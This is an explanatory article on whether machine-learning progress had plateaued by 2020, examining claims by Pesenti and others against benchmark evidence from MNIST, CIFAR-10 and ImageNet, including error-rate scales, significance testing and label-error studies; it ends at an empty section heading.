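# Had AI research plateaued in 2020? The evidence from benchmarks

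## The claim that AI progress had stalled by 2020

In 2019 and 2020 a number of researchers, investors and journalists said that progress in artificial intelligence was levelling off. They were talking mostly about machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn tasks from examples instead of following rules written by a person. Machine learning was behind most of the advances of the 2010s, from recognising faces to translating text. Researchers tracked those advances with benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing methods, and much of the case for a plateau also came from benchmarks. Some people meant that scores were already close to the maximum, some that many published improvements were illusory, and others that the whole field was slowing down. Articles and forum threads of the time often combined these claims, although evidence for one may not support the others.

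### How a benchmark works

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) divides a benchmark into four parts: a problem, a fixed dataset, a scoring rule and a public ranking. Its example is MNIST, a collection of small grey images of handwritten digits. The problem is to identify the digit in each image. The score is accuracy, the share of test images that a program gets right. A program that identifies 9,700 out of 10,000 digits correctly has an accuracy of 97% and an error rate of 3%. If a later program reaches 98%, the gain is one percentage point.

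Researchers divide their data into a training set, a validation set and a test set. The training set contains many examples with the right answers. A learning method runs over these examples and adjusts the program's internal numbers, called parameters, until most of its answers match. The result is a model. The researcher chooses other settings, called hyperparameters, such as how large each adjustment should be (the learning rate) or how many layers to give a neural network, which is a model made of many simple connected units. Tuning means searching for the hyperparameters that give the best score. To compare settings, the researcher scores each version of the model on the validation set, which played no part in training. The best of a hundred versions tends to have been partly lucky, so its validation score is a little too high. Researchers use the test set to correct for this. Under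 the strict rule in DESTINY's *Glossary*, they hold it back from the whole development cycle and use it once.

With $n$ test examples, each a question $x_i$ with an official answer $y_i$, the model $f$ has the error rate

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i),$$

where $\ell$ is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. What researchers want to know is the expected error, $R(f) = \mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X), Y)]$, which is how often the model would fail on an endless supply of fresh examples of the same kind. Freiesleben and Zezulka give conditions under which the test score is a sound estimate of it. The model must be independent of the test examples, the examples must be independent draws from a single source, and there must be enough of them.

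In practice the test examples do influence the models. Moritz Hardt recalls in the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* that statisticians wanted test sets locked in a vault, but machine-learning researchers put them on the internet. Once a team changes its model in response to a score on the public ranking (the leaderboard), the score can keep rising while the model gets no better at the task. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) describes this danger. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019) examined more than a hundred contests on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions. They compared the public ranking, which contestants could consult as they worked, with the final ranking on data that the organisers used only once. To their mild surprise,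 they found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

The top entry on a leaderboard is the state of the art. A new paper normally claims to beat it, or at least to beat a baseline, an older or simpler method used for comparison. Uneven tuning can distort this comparison even if nobody touches the test set. If researchers spend a month tuning their own method and run the old one on its default settings, the new method may win for that reason alone. For example, *Running Fast, Standing Still*, an item in the newsletter The Batch, reports that the LSTM, a network design from 1997, outscored newer rivals on language tests once researchers adjusted its hyperparameters.

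A benchmark score supports a claim about progress only when combined with further assumptions. Freiesleben and Zezulka write this as $M(F) \wedge A \rightarrow I$, meaning that measurements of a set of models $F$, together with assumptions $A$, support an inference $I$. ImageNet, for example, is a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes. The AI Index (2019), a yearly survey of the field, treated accuracy on it as a proxy for broader progress in image recognition. This assumes that results on ImageNet carry over to other collections of images and that sorting photographs into those classes captures what people mean by recognising images. The first assumption holds only in part. When researchers test the same models on other image sets, the models mostly keep their order, but their accuracy changes. A leaderboard is therefore a more reliable guide to which of two models is better than to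 how good either one is, and the plateau debate was largely about the accuracy figures.

### Who said that progress was stalling

Jérôme Pesenti, Facebook's vice president of AI, gave an early warning about cost. In July 2019, he told a conference that companies like Facebook and Google were already reaching the most computing power they could afford for a single experiment (VentureBeat, *Facebook VP*, 2019). He cited an analysis by the AI company OpenAI, which found that the computation used for record-setting systems had grown about tenfold a year since 2012. He expected more computation to keep bringing gains, but more slowly, because nobody could sustain that growth.

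Pesenti put it more sharply in an interview with Wired that December. In the passages that Becker's Hospital Review reproduced in *Facebook VP*, he said a top experiment might then cost seven figures, but nobody could afford one that cost nine or ten. If costs rose tenfold a year, they would reach nine figures in two years. "At some point we're going to hit the wall," he said, adding that in many ways the field already had. But he also said that not every area had reached the limit of scaling, and Fudzilla's *AI about to hit a wall* (2019) quotes him as saying that "the field is still progressing fast". Mic's headline for the same interview, *Artificial intelligence development is starting to slow down*, attributes that claim to Pesenti, although he had been talking about a rate of spending that could not last.

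How soon rising costs would limit progress depended on how much companies were willing to spend. *The Colliding Exponentials of AI*, an October 2020 post on the discussion site LessWrong, put the training cost of GPT-3, the largest language model of its type at the time, at $4.6 million. It compared that with the $26 billion that Google's parent company had spent on research and development in 2019, and guessed that the largest training runs would cost between $1 billion and $10 billion by 2030. The post agreed with Pesenti that tenfold annual growth had to end, but differed on how much room remained before it did.

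Other statements described a mood. "There is a general feeling of plateau," Verena Rieser, a professor of conversational AI at Heriot-Watt University, told the BBC for *Researchers: Are we on the cusp of an 'AI winter'?* in January 2020. In the same article, Gary Marcus of New York University spoke of a growing realisation that current techniques could go only so far. Koray Kavukcuoglu, vice president of research at the Google-owned laboratory DeepMind, instead expected the next decade to bring more general systems. None of them offered a measurement. The phrase "AI winter" was also vague. On a panel that AIhub (2020) published in March, the roboticist Oskar von Stryk pointed out that it could refer to cooling expectations, falling funding or a lack of progress. Another panellist, Steve Hanson, thought people usually meant the funding.

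Matthew Hutson's article "Core progress in AI has stalled in some fields", published in the journal *Science* on 29 May 2020, offered more evidence. Hutson drew on studies that re-examined published results in areas such as image retrieval, product recommendation and pruning (shrinking a neural network by removing parameters). According to *Running Fast, Standing Still*, some apparent breakthroughs were combinations of small tweaks, and others came from weak baselines or unequal tuning.

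Later accounts made the finding stronger or broader than it was. Blalock, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues (2020), in *What Is the State of Neural Network Pruning?*, had concluded that papers on pruning tested their methods so inconsistently that it was hard to determine how much progress the field had made. *Running Fast, Standing Still* reported this as a finding that the techniques had not improved in a decade, which the study did not show. TechSpot's *Some advances in AI have been exaggerated* went further and asked whether things were progressing "even substantially at all". Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Ever Live Up to Its Hype?* kept the words "in some fields", but made the finding part of a general case against AI, alongside complaints about secret code and disappointing start-ups.

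In October 2020 the investors Hogarth and Benaich (2020) wrote in *State of AI Report*: "Many practitioners feel that progress in mature areas of ML is stagnant." They were describing mature areas only, and did not say that AI as a whole had stalled. The slide cites no survey and names no practitioner, so we can't tell how many people felt this or which areas they had in mind. The sentence follows a projection that lowering ImageNet's error rate to 1% would cost an absurd sum without new research breakthroughs. Other slides in the report show progress. The computation needed to reach a fixed score on ImageNet had halved every 16 months since 2012, and more than a dozen teams had passed the human baseline on GLUE, a set of language tests.

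The fullest statement of the plateau view that autumn came from a commenter under *The Colliding Exponentials of AI*. The commenter wrote that ImageNet scores seemed to have "reached a cap" at around human level or a bit below, though perhaps people had just got bored of the benchmark. The commenter also said that most improvements in computer vision came from tuning, and that on the whole the world had not much more AI-powered technology than in the 1980s.

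The claim about tuning relies on an unusual definition. Asked to clarify, the commenter replied that algorithms and network designs are themselves hyperparameters, with a partial exception for the move from LSTMs to attention, the mechanism central to newer language models. By that definition, almost any invention counts as tuning, including many that a careful retest would confirm. The complaint is therefore much weaker than the one in Science, which was that the new method's advantage disappeared under a fair comparison. The commenter also admitted leaning towards "exponential improvement" in the end, but suspected that personal incentives were behind that view.

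### Three claims and the evidence each one needs

People who claim that scores were near their ceiling usually argue that if the leading models score 97% and the maximum is 100%, little is left to gain. The Next Platform quotes a researcher named Deng making a similar argument about an error rate of 4.7%, which was close to the human rate. Deng said that more data and computing power could lower it "a little bit more, but not much more".

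ImageNet scores could also suggest that progress had stalled by 2020. The AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021* (2021) reports that the best systems had the right label among their top five guesses for 97.9% of the images, or 98.8% with extra training data. It describes performance as starting to flatten on some of the largest vision benchmarks and gives this as a reason to build harder ones. Testing whether models had reached a benchmark's ceiling requires knowing the highest score a perfect model could get, which may be below 100% if some official answers are wrong. It also requires knowing whether models that tie on the old test score differently on a harder one. If they do, research is still progressing but the old test can no longer measure it.

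Testing whether reported gains were real requires rerunning old and new methods on the same data, with equal effort spent on tuning and preferably on test examples that nobody has seen before. How close the scores are to 100% is irrelevant to that test. The claim that a benchmark's gains were not real is also in tension with the claim that the benchmark was nearly finished, because a score has to climb before it can reach a ceiling. The best reported error rate in the ImageNet contest fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015, and anyone who says that ImageNet was nearly finished by 2020 has accepted that much of that fall was real. Retests are also weak evidence about other fields, because researchers tend to recheck an area when something in it looks wrong. The areas in Hutson's article are therefore not a representative sample of machine learning, and the share of them that failed cannot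 be used to estimate the share that would fail elsewhere.

Neither kind of evidence is enough to show that AI as a whole was slowing. That would require comparing the rate of progress with earlier years across many tasks, including new ones. Researchers stop using a test once it no longer distinguishes between models, so scores on long-running benchmarks tend to stay flat near the top even in a year of rapid progress. The AI Index recorded flattening in vision and, in the same chapter, progress in language so fast that it had begun to outpace the tests. An average over the older vision benchmarks would have missed that progress, including GPT-3. Pesenti's argument about cost does apply to AI as a whole, but it is a forecast. Tenfold growth in spending must end at some point, but that does not show whether progress had already slowed by 2020.

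## How much room a 97% score leaves on MNIST and CIFAR-10

MNIST and CIFAR-10 are old image recognition benchmarks, each with ten possible answers and 10,000 test images. By 2020, the best scores on both were well above 97%. A model that scores 97% gets 300 images wrong. The room for improvement depends on how many of those 300 a better model could get right, and on how many fewer errors it must make before the difference is more than luck.

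### The two tests and their best scores

Yann LeCun, Corinna Cortes and Christopher Burges made MNIST in 1994 from digits that high-school students and employees of the US Census Bureau had written on forms. In *Cold Case* (2019), Yadav and Bottou traced the digits back to their writers. Students wrote the first 5,001 test digits, and only 48 Census employees wrote the other 4,999. The employees wrote so cleanly that their digits add little to the total error.

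CIFAR-10 is harder than MNIST. Alex Krizhevsky, who made it with Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton, describes it as 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, each showing an airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship or truck. Models train on 50,000 of the images and are tested on the other 10,000, which include 1,000 from each class.

The table below gives the best published scores for years with a new record. Most figures up to 2015 come from Rodrigo Benenson's web page *Classification datasets results*. The 1998 figure is from Keysers (2007), *Comparison and Combination of State-of-the-art Techniques for Handwritten Character Recognition*, and both MNIST figures for 2020 are from An, Lee and colleagues (2020), *An Ensemble of Simple Convolutional Neural Network Models for MNIST Digit Recognition*. For CIFAR-10, Thoma lists the 2017 record on a personal site, and *A Survey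 on Neural Architecture Search* (2019) mentions the 2018 record. The last two CIFAR-10 scores are from Kolesnikov, Beyer and colleagues (2019), *Big Transfer (BiT)*, and Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*.

| Year | MNIST accuracy | MNIST errors | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 99.30% | 70 | – | – |
| 2002 | 99.44% | 56 | – | – |
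| 2003 | 99.60% | 40 | – | – |
| 2006 | 99.61% | 39 | – | – |
| 2010 | 99.65% | 35 | – | – |
| 2011 | – | – | 80% | 2,000 |
| 2012 | 99.77% | 23 | 90.5% | 950 |
| 2013 | 99.79% | 21 | 90.68% | 932 |
| 2014 | – | – | 93.72% | 628 |
| 2015 | – | – | 96.53% | 347 |
| 2017 | – | – | 97.28% | 272 |
| 2018 | – | – | 99.0% | 100 |
| 2019 | – | – | 99.4% | 60 |
| 2020 | 99.84%, then 99.91% | 16, then 9 | 99.50% | 50 |

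The 2020 record on CIFAR-10 may have been even higher, because Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020) also reported a new best score that October in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*.

On MNIST, 97% is easy to reach. Yadav and Bottou got 97.05% from k-nearest neighbours, a simple method that finds the training images most similar to a new digit and takes a vote among their labels. On CIFAR-10, 97% was about the state of the art in 2017, and by 2020 the best models made less than a fifth as many mistakes.

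People had underestimated the ceiling before. When the record on CIFAR-10 was about 80%, Andrej Karpathy sorted 400 of the images by hand and got about 94% right. In *Lessons learned from manually classifying CIFAR-10* (2011), he suspected that programs might reach 85–90%. In a note added in 2015, when the record was 95%, he called that prediction "way off". Models could also beat his 94%, because some of the images are so small and unclear that a person has to guess, and a model with 50,000 training examples can guess better.

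### What one more point is worth

A rise in accuracy from $a_1$ to $a_2$ removes this share of the errors:

$$\frac{a_2 - a_1}{1 - a_1}.$$

Raising accuracy from 50% to 51% removes 2% of the errors. Raising it from 97% to 98% removes a third, cutting 300 errors to 200 on a 10,000-image test set, and raising it from 97% to 99.7% removes 90%. CIFAR-10 accuracy rose only 2.2 points between 2017 and 2020, but that removed 82% of the errors.

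The remaining errors can matter in practice, for example in reading postcodes, which Keysers gives as one use of digit recognition. If a machine reads five-digit codes and its mistakes on different digits are independent, 97% accuracy per digit means it gets the whole code right 86% of the time ($0.97^5$) and misreads about one envelope in seven. At 98%, it misreads about one in ten, and at 99.7% about one in 67. The blog post *Benchmarks are saturated!!* makes the same point about AI agents, programs that carry out long series of steps, in which small inaccuracies accumulate.

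### Plain and logarithmic scales

Anyone who plots accuracy against time on these tests will see a curve that climbs and then flattens. It has to flatten, since accuracy cannot pass 100%. Suppose a field removes a fixed share of its remaining errors every year, so that the error rate after $t$ years is $e_t = e_0 r^t$ with $r$ below 1. Accuracy, $1 - e_0 r^t$, then gains less each year although the field works at the same pace throughout. The quantity

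$$-\log_{10} e_t = -\log_{10} e_0 + t \log_{10}(1/r)$$

rises in a straight line. On this log-error scale, cutting the errors to a tenth always adds 1, and halving them always adds 0.30.

| Test and period | Gain in accuracy | Errors divided by | Rise on the log scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2011–2015 | 16.5 points | 5.8 | 0.76 |
| CIFAR-10, 2015–2020 | 3.0 points | 6.9 | 0.84 |
| MNIST, 1998–2003 | 0.30 points | 1.75 | 0.24 |
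| MNIST, 2003–2013 | 0.19 points | 1.9 | 0.28 |
| MNIST, 2013–early 2020 | 0.05 points | 1.3 | 0.12 |

The error rate on CIFAR-10 fell by about 35% a year up to 2015 and 32% a year afterwards, so progress looks nearly steady on a log scale, though it seems to collapse after 2015 on a plain one. That steadiness depends a good deal on extra data. The models that set the 2019 and 2020 records had first trained on some 300 million other photographs, and methods that didn't use extra photographs improved less. *AutoAugment* (2018), which trains on automatically altered copies of the images, had an error rate of about 1.5%, and *A Survey on Neural Architecture Search* reduced it to 1.33% a year later by adding another kind of alteration.

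The log scale doesn't make progress look steady on every benchmark. On MNIST, progress still slows down, at least until the last result of 2020. It took five years to cut the errors from 70 to 40, ten more to reach 21, and almost seven more to reach 16.

The right scale depends on the question. The plain scale suits counting the mistakes that a better model would prevent, since a gain of one point prevents 100 mistakes in 10,000 images whether it starts from 60% or from 97%. The log scale suits questions about pace and about long chains of steps, where halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of chain a model can complete without a mistake. But the log scale is a poor guide once only a handful of errors remain, because it treats going from two errors to one as equal to going from 2,000 to 1,000, when the smaller change could easily be luck.

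### How much of a gain could be luck

A different 10,000 images from the same source would have given a slightly different score. The usual measure of this luck is the standard error, which for a model with accuracy $p$ on $n$ independent images is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.97 \times 0.03}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.0017,$$

or 0.17 points. About 95% of such test sets would put the score within two standard errors of the model's true accuracy, so a result of 97% is compatible with anything from roughly 96.7% to 97.3%. Nearer the top the noise shrinks in points but grows as a share of the errors. With 300 errors the standard error is about 17 images, or 6% of the count. With 16 errors it is 4 images, or 25%.

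Now compare two models on the same 10,000 images, one with 300 errors and one with 270. If each had faced its own random test set, the gap of 0.30 points would be only 1.3 standard errors, which luck alone would produce about one time in five. But they faced the same images, and any image that both get right or both get wrong tells us nothing about which is better. Let $b$ be the number of images that only the first model gets wrong, and $c$ the number that only the second gets wrong. If the models were equally good, each of these images would be like the toss of a fair coin. McNemar's test compares the gap with what such tosses would produce:

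$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}.$$

Chance alone gives a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time.

If the models share 200 errors, then $b = 100$ and $c = 70$. The statistic is $30^2/170 = 5.3$, and the probability of a gap this large by chance (the p-value) is about 0.02. If they share only 100 errors, then $b = 200$ and $c = 170$, the statistic is $30^2/370 = 2.4$, and the p-value is about 0.12. The accuracies are the same in both cases, so readers of a leaderboard that lists only accuracies can't tell whether a 0.3-point lead is convincing.

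Yadav and Bottou use the same test in square-root form and give an example in which two models make 200 and 170 errors, 160 of them shared. The second model's lead would remain significant after correcting for as many as 4,545 comparisons on the same test set. The individual accuracies are much less certain. After only 50 experiments, the margin on the first model's 2% error rate is half a percentage point either way, too wide to tell the two models apart. Yadav and Bottou also say that a lead of four images in 10,000 can be enough. That would require the better model to make no mistakes that the other avoids, and even then their formula slightly overstates the significance, because four tosses of a fair coin all come up heads one time in sixteen.

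Keysers checked four real MNIST systems this way in 2006, with error rates from 0.42% to 0.63%. He redrew the test set at random many times to see how often each system came out ahead. A lead of 0.07 points held up in 60% of the redrawn sets, little better than chance, while a lead of 0.14 points held up in 96%. The systems made quite different mistakes, and only eight images were misclassified by all four. This made small leads hard to establish, but it also meant that combining the systems could correct some of their errors. Keysers estimated that a vote among them would lower the error rate to 0.35%.

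All of this concerns random variation from the choice of test images. Retraining the same network from a different random start also changes the score, and McNemar's test on a single pair of models does not account for this.

### Wrong labels lower the ceiling

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller searched ten well-known datasets in two stages to estimate how often the official answers in test sets are wrong.

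First, they had a model estimate the probability of every class for each test image, using a version that had not trained on that image. For each class, they averaged the model's probability for that class over the images with that label and used the average as a threshold. If an image labeled "cat" passed the threshold for "dog", it counted as a likely dog. The researchers used these counts to estimate how many labels were wrong, then flagged that many images, starting with those where the probability of another class most exceeded that of the official label.

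Next, five crowd workers looked at each flagged image beside clear examples of both classes. They chose the official label, the model's alternative, both or neither. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three of the five supported it.

On MNIST, the workers rejected 15 of 100 flagged labels, or 0.15% of the test set. On CIFAR-10, they rejected 54 of 275, or 0.54%. Of those 54 images, a majority agreed on the model's alternative for 18 and said that neither label fitted for four. The workers reached no majority on the other 32, so the official labels may still be right. A perfect model would score 99.46% on CIFAR-10 if it was marked wrong on all 54, and 99.78% if it was marked wrong on only the 22 labels that a majority rejected. The true ceilings on both tests could be lower, because nobody checked the unflagged images. When experts checked a sample of unflagged images on ImageNet, they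 found enough further errors to raise the estimated share of wrong labels from 6% to nearly 20%.

Most of the room left for a model at 97% is real, because at most 15 of its 300 errors on MNIST and 54 of its 300 on CIFAR-10 could be due to labels that the workers rejected. Bad labels matter a great deal for the records of 2020. The MNIST model with 16 errors was already about as good as the labels allowed, which may explain why the log-scale curve had flattened. Keysers had expected this in 2006, because some of the digits could be a 4 or a 9 and no system can tell which from the image alone.

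The model with nine errors made fewer than a perfect reader would be expected to make. It must have matched the official answer on at least six of the 15 digits whose labels the workers rejected. It helped that An and colleagues picked the networks for that result by their scores on the test set, whereas combinations drawn at random averaged 99.81%. A model can also learn the labellers' habits if the training set contains the same kinds of mistake. Northcutt and colleagues found that larger models tended to reproduce wrong labels more often than smaller ones. On the 18 correctable images in CIFAR-10, a network called VGG-19 matched the wrong label nine times and the corrected one seven times. VGG-11, a smaller network of the same family, matched the wrong label five times and the corrected one 12 times. Eighteen images are very few, but the pattern also appeared on 1,428 images from ImageNet.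 Over the whole test set, removing the bad labels left the ranking of models largely unchanged.

### When a small gain near the top matters

A small gain is valuable if mistakes are costly, the gain is larger than the noise and the images in daily use resemble those in the test. A bank that reads a million digits a day would make 10,000 fewer mistakes by going from 97% to 98%. Going from 99.84% to 99.91% would in theory prevent 700 mistakes a day, but the bank would have no good reason to expect that gain. The lead is only seven test images, was chosen on the test set and is beyond the limit that the labels set on measurable accuracy.

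CIFAR-10 still had room for useful gains in 2020. Foret and colleagues cut a standard network's error rate from 2.2% to 1.6% by changing only the training procedure. They ran each version five times, and the gap was several times the margin of error. Gains on CIFAR-10 can also carry over to other images. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* reports that a 4.9-point lead on CIFAR-10 grew to 10.3 points on newly collected images.

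The gap between the last two records is harder to interpret. Dosovitskiy and colleagues report accuracies of 99.50% for their model and 99.37% for Kolesnikov and colleagues' model, each averaged over three runs, or 50 errors against 63. If we treat each average as the result of a single model, the difference would be significant under McNemar's test only if the two models shared at least 35 errors, and we can't tell from the accuracies whether they did. On CIFAR-100, which has images of the same size but 100 classes, the same two models scored 94.55% and 93.51%. That gap is about three standard errors even if the models share no more mistakes than chance would produce.

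## ImageNet scores and the faults in its labels

Much of the talk of a plateau concerned ImageNet, which is harder than CIFAR-10 because it has 1,000 classes, including 118 breeds of dog. Models train on 1.2 million images. A yearly contest from 2010 to 2017 scored them on images with secret labels, but most papers report accuracy on a public validation set of 50,000 images, which in practice serves as the test set.

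Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which the model's most confident answer matches the official label. Top-5 accuracy allows five guesses per image. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the organisers' account of the contest, defines the top-5 error over $N$ images as

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \min_{j} d(c_{ij}, C_i),$$

where $C_i$ is the label of image $i$, $c_{i1}, \ldots, c_{i5}$ are the guesses, and $d$ is 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch. One match among the five is enough. The extra guesses make allowance for photographs that show several things but have only one label. They can also make the task too easy. As Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) point out in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, the 1,000 classes include five kinds of turtle, and a model that sees a turtle can simply name all five.

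### Scores from 2012 to 2026

AlexNet, a neural network from the University of Toronto, won the 2012 contest with a top-5 error rate of 16.4%, compared with 25.8% for the previous year's winner. The next three winners lowered the rate to 11.7%, 6.7% and 3.57%, a reduction of between 29% and 47% each time.

The table below gives top-1 accuracy because most later papers report it. The figures up to 2016 and the one for 2018 come from Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues' *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020). The 2017 figure comes from a retest by Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), and the last two come from an archived leaderboard, OpenCodePapers' *image classification on imagenet*. Each year is when the design first appeared.

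| Year | Network | Top-1 accuracy | Gain in points | Errors removed | Extra training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | AlexNet | 56.36% | – | – | no |
| 2014 | VGG-16 | 71.56% | 15.2 (two years) | 35% (two years) | no |
| 2015 | ResNet-152 | 78.24% | 6.7 | 23% | no |
| 2016 | ResNeXt-101 | 79.18% | 0.9 | 4% | no |
| 2017 | PNASNet | 82.9% | 3.7 | 18% | no |
| 2018 | ResNeXt-101, larger version | 85.40% | 2.5 | 15% | yes |
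| 2019 | Noisy Student | 88.4% | 3.0 | 21% | yes |
| 2020 | EfficientNet-L2 with SAM | 88.61% | 0.2 | 2% | yes |

The early figures are for a single public version of each network, and some teams did better at the time. The 2021 AI Index lists an error rate of about 40% for the best model of December 2012, so the first gain in the table is probably a few points too large.

On this measure, 2020 was a flat year. Scores stayed flat until January 2021, when a team at Google reached 90.2%, removing 14% of the remaining errors. The leaderboard lists that score under March 2020, presumably the date of the paper's first version. Progress in 2016 also looks slow in the table, and a large gain followed.

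Extra data accounts for about half of the later progress. From 2018 on, the record-holding models were first trained on huge collections of other photographs, such as a billion images from Instagram. By early 2021, the best model trained with extra data made 43% fewer errors than PNASNet. Without extra data, the best score rose from PNASNet's 82.9% to 86.5%, a 21% reduction in errors.

The scores then stalled. Stanford HAI's *AI Benchmarks Hit Saturation* (2023) reports a best accuracy of 91% in 2021 and a gain of 0.1 points in 2022. In May 2026, a score of 91.0% from 2022 still led the leaderboard in CodeSOTA's *ImageNet-1k, still the deciding test* (2026). Even so, top-1 accuracy on ImageNet is still the most widely reported number in visual recognition, according to *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026).

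Whether the remaining 9% was within reach depends on the labels.

### New labels for the old images

ImageNet's makers searched the web for pictures of a class and asked people whether each picture showed it. The people judged one class at a time without seeing the alternatives, so a school bus could pass as a "passenger car". A photograph of a desk with a monitor, a keyboard and a mouse was labeled with whichever class the search had started from. A few classes are also duplicates, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses".

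Beyer and colleagues relabelled the validation set in June 2020. They collected the labels that 19 models proposed for each image and added the original label. That gave an average of 13 candidates per image, too many for people to check. Five experts labelled 256 images, and the researchers used those labels to find six models whose proposals covered 97% of the right labels with an average of 7.4 candidates per image. The researchers kept the original label where all the models agreed with it, which left 24,889 images for people to judge.

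Five crowd workers judged each of these images against up to eight candidate labels, answering yes, no or maybe for each label. The researchers combined the answers with a statistical method that estimates how reliable each worker is. For animals, they counted the original label as a sixth vote, because crowd workers are poor at telling species apart. This produced 57,553 labels for 46,837 images. The researchers dropped the other 3,163 images, which had no label left. On the new test, called ReaL, a model's answer counts as right if it is any of the image's accepted labels.

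Every model scores higher on ReaL than on the original labels, but the gaps between models are smaller:

| Older and newer network | Gain on original labels | Gain on new labels |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 to ResNet-152 | 6.7 points | 5.8 points |
| ResNet-152 to NASNet-A Large | 4.4 points | 2.8 points |
| NASNet-A Large to Noisy Student | 5.8 points | 3.0 points |

Each extra point on the original labels went with 0.86 points on the new ReaL labels among the weaker half of the models, but only 0.51 among the stronger half. In the last comparison on the leaderboard at the time, Noisy Student led BiT-L, from *Big Transfer*, by 0.8 points on the original labels but only 0.01 on ReaL.

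Part of the reason is that the stronger models had learned which of several correct labels ImageNet tends to use. For example, most images in the class "desktop computer" also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, all of which are ImageNet classes. A model that recognised everything and picked one of the right labels at random would match the official label about 30% of the time. Noisy Student matched it 71% of the time, so it must have picked up cues to the official label. Learning such cues raises a model's score without making it better at recognising what is in the picture. The older VGG-16 also beat random picking on this class, with 60%, but on the ambiguous classes as a whole only the recent top models did so consistently.

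The gains on ImageNet were real but smaller than the original scores suggested, both in points and in the share of errors removed. From NASNet-A Large to Noisy Student, the error rate fell by 33% on the original labels and by 24% on the new ones. One participant in the online debate of 2020 drew the opposite conclusion from the same paper, that progress was much larger than the raw scores suggested. This reading relied on a follow-up study in which people sorted the models' supposed mistakes into clear mistakes, correct answers and cases they couldn't decide. More accurate models made fewer clear mistakes, which Beyer and colleagues take as a sign of genuine progress. But anyone would expect fewer clear mistakes from a model with a higher score, so this doesn't make the gain larger than the score indicates.

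The participant was also right that when a recent model and the original label disagreed and only one of them was correct, it was more often the model. The original labels score 90.0% on ReaL, while Noisy Student and BiT-L both score 90.5%.

Volkov and colleagues repeated the exercise more thoroughly in 2026. Seven trained annotators went through all 50,000 images, drawing boxes around the objects and consulting suggestions from AI models. They judged about 12% of the original labels wrong, including those on the 3.8% of images that show nothing from any of the 1,000 classes. A third of the images show objects from several classes.

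If those judgements are sound, a model that always gave a correct answer would match at most about 88% of the official labels, and fewer unless it also guessed which of several correct answers ImageNet had chosen. The record at the end of 2020 was 88.61%. Top-1 accuracy on the old labels was therefore saturated by then, and any model that scored above about 88% was repeating some of the official mistakes.

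The 2026 figures show some sign of this. On the 48,114 images that show at least one ImageNet class, EVA-02, the most accurate model tested, matched 91.33% of the old labels and 91.38% of the new ones. It matched the old labels on about 43,940 images, and the old label was right on no more than 42,570 of those. So it must have matched the old label on at least 1,370 of the 4,150 images where that label was wrong, or about a third. Some of these matches could be ordinary mistakes, such as confusing two nearly identical desert vipers. GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model that did not learn from ImageNet's labels in the same way, scored 72.5% on the old labels and 77.6% on the new ones.

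Even so, the best models still made real mistakes. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) examined the remaining errors of top models on a test that accepted any valid label, where the best models scored above 97%. Nearly half of the supposed mistakes turned out to be acceptable answers, but human reviewers judged 40% to be obviously wrong.

### New images

Testing whether years of tuning had fitted the models to those particular 50,000 photographs requires new images, not just new labels. Recht and colleagues had run this test in 2019 for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, making a new test set in the same way as the old one. They took photographs uploaded in the same period to Flickr, the original source. Crowd workers saw 48 images at a time and picked out those that belonged to a given class. The share of workers who picked an image is its selection frequency. The researchers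 chose ten images per class so that the selection frequencies resembled those of the original set, and removed wrong labels by hand. The final set had 10,000 images.

Every model did worse. PNASNet fell from 82.9% to 72.2% and AlexNet from 56.5% to 44.0%, and the usual drop was 11 to 14 points. The order of the models hardly changed. Out of more than 60, ResNet-152 stayed in 21st place and AlexNet in 64th, while PNASNet went from first to third. A straight line fits the results well:

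$$\text{new accuracy} = 1.11 \times \text{old accuracy} - 20.2\%.$$

So each point gained on the old images came with a gain of slightly more than one point on the new ones. Newer models lost slightly less accuracy than older models when the images changed. If their lead had come from tuning on the test set, they would have lost more.

The drop seems to come mostly from how the researchers picked the images. When they accepted only images with a selection frequency of at least 0.7, the average drop shrank from 11.8 points to 3.2, and when they took the most often selected images, accuracy rose by 2.1 points. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, then found a flaw in the matching. Only about ten workers rated each image, so some images got a high selection frequency by luck, and the new set was harder than it appeared. After they corrected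 for this, 3.6 points of the drop, plus or minus 1.5, remained unexplained. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) instead attributes a substantial part of the drop to the new set having more images that show several objects.

These results do not contradict those of Beyer and colleagues. Recht and colleagues copied ImageNet's labelling procedure, so a model that had learned the procedure's biases would keep its advantage on the new images. The best model they tested also predates the big gains from extra data, and the gains on old and new labels diverged among the strongest models. The new images rule out tuning to the test set as the explanation for the gains up to 82.9%, but they provide little evidence about the last six points gained before the end of 2020.

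### How well people do

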